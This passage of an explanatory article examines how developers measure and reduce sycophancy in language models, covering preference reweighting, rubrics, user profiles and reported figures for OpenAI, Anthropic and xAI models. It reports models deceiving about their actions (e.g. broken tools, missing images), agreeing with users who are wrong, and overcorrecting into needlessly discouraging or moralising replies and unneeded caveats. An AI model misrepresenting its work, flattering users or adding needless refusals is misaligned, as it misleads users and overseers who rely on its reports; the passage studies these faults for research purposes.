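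OpenAI then measured deception, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. The table compares gpt-5-thinking with o3, the company's previous reasoning model.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in coding tasks | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Deception with broken browsing tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Deception about missing images | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Recall on AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

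AbstentionBench tests whether a model declines to answer questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable. The gain on this broader benchmark was modest, while the large gains came on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new tasks. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer who wants a model to correct founders, patients and voters should train it on tasks involving all three.

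### Preference data, rubrics and profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing on more representative annotators, then checking preference data by the validity of the user's claim, the user's openness to disagreement and the subject. Developers would reweight the comparisons so that training doesn't push the model towards agreement where users need correcting. The researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced data.

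Reweighting has to account for which answers raters preferred in each group of comparisons. If 60% of raters prefer the smooth rewrite to the correction, giving such comparisons more weight trains the reward model to favour the rewrite more strongly. In Chatbot Arena, answers that agreed with invalid moral claims won often enough that giving those comparisons extra weight would do harm. The developer could instead count each win for a correction one and a half times, which turns a 60–40 split into an even one. This removes the preference for the rewrite even where raters had a good reason for it, such as a clumsily written correction.

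The weights would also differ between datasets. As the stakes went from low to high, the preference for more agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

Another option is to have someone other than the user rate the answers. If raters reward agreement because they share the user's mistake, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, independent raters should produce a less sycophantic reward. Shapira and colleagues also see their results as supporting feedback based on explicit rules or on other models, which need not inherit raters' biases. But a rule that rewards "supportiveness" can bring the same bias back, as in the experiment with judges' rubrics.

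Rewriting a rubric may do little to reduce inappropriate agreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each pleasant value lowered it by only about a point on average, compared with the neutral rubric. The experiment did not test a rubric that still rewards support but no longer penalises disagreement, which is the version most developers would want.

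The same researchers suggest summarising user profiles differently, or leaving them out when a task calls for factual correction. Neither change requires retraining, so either can also be used to test whether the profile caused the inappropriate agreement. Hiding profiles only for high-stakes questions would be a poor rule, because a matched profile raised inappropriate agreement almost as much at medium stakes (6.94 points) as at high stakes (6.99 points). Without the profile, the model lacks information it should use, such as the founder's past success in keeping subscribers.

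### What developers have measured

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI moved from changing instructions to changing rewards. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5 system card that system prompts are easy to modify but affect answers less than post-training does. For GPT-5, it took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

OpenAI reports an offline and an online measure of sycophancy. In the offline test, the model answers a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could elicit a bad response. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main (the faster model that replaced it) scored 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040, where lower is better. The online measure is the prevalence of sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. It was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users with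 gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and gives only the relative change.

The online result is the more persuasive of the two, because it comes from ordinary conversations and measures sycophancy instead of approval. OpenAI does not say in its discussion of the results whether the grader used in these tests also supplied the reward. If it did, part of the improvement could come from answers that the grader misjudges. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in more than this reward, so the figures don't show how much the reward contributed. They also don't show what went wrong in April, since a direct penalty would reduce sycophancy under any of the explanations.

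Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, in which the model is excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising towards the user. This looks like overcorrection, though the two changes could have separate causes.

By contrast, measured sycophancy increased in an earlier xAI model, Grok 4.1. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports scores from xAI's model card for how readily the model agrees with users who are clearly wrong. The score rose from 0.07 in Grok 4 to 0.19 in Grok 4.1 with extended thinking and 0.23 without it. The Decoder suggests that xAI's push for emotional intelligence made the model more sycophantic. This explanation is consistent with the experiments on warmth, but comparing two releases cannot establish it.

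Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies, because each company uses its own prompts, grader and definition. Even one company's figures can stop being comparable over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores generally shouldn't be compared with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. A developer who wants to track sycophancy over several years has to rerun the old models on the current test.

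### Keeping warmth without needless disagreement

A penalty on agreement can make a model colder even if the reward doesn't penalise warmth directly. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers are warm but only 40% of corrections are. When the penalty lowers agreement from 53% to 20%, the share of warm answers falls from 61% to 48%. This follows from the covariance theorem, because warmth is correlated with agreement, which the reward now penalises.

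A company that removed a reward like Meta's heart reward would risk losing some user approval, especially in relationship support and companionship, where Meta's reward raised approval most.

The loss is avoidable, because people can be kind when they correct each other. If better SFT examples made 70% of corrections warm, 72% of all answers would be warm and agreement would stay at 20%. Making the model colder also doesn't reliably reduce sycophancy. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, 19 of the 20 opposite rubrics produced less inappropriate agreement than the neutral one, and the exception was the one for the opposite of empathy.

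Developers already track a similar pair of faults in safety training. OpenAI tests whether its models handle harmful requests safely and whether they refuse harmless ones. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both over recent models and was less likely to add needlessly judgemental caveats. A company could similarly report both inappropriate agreement and needless disagreement when it measures sycophancy. A reduction in inappropriate agreement would then count as an improvement only if needless disagreement had not increased.

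### Behaviours that still have no weight

Rewarding one behaviour does not directly improve related ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 with a reward against sycophancy, it said it was still researching emotional dependency, which it described as hard to measure and apparently rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* later introduced a test set for emotional reliance and compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on 3 October. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising and responding to distress, and it reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

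The new signal can also weaken behaviours that the old recipe protected. Diluting the existing signals shrinks the reward gaps but can't reverse them. A gap can reverse only if the new signal penalises a wanted behaviour, which could easily happen if a sycophancy detector classifies clarifying questions as evasion, or sympathy as endorsement. The developer therefore has to repeat the reward audit for every other behaviour on the list, with the sycophancy score included.
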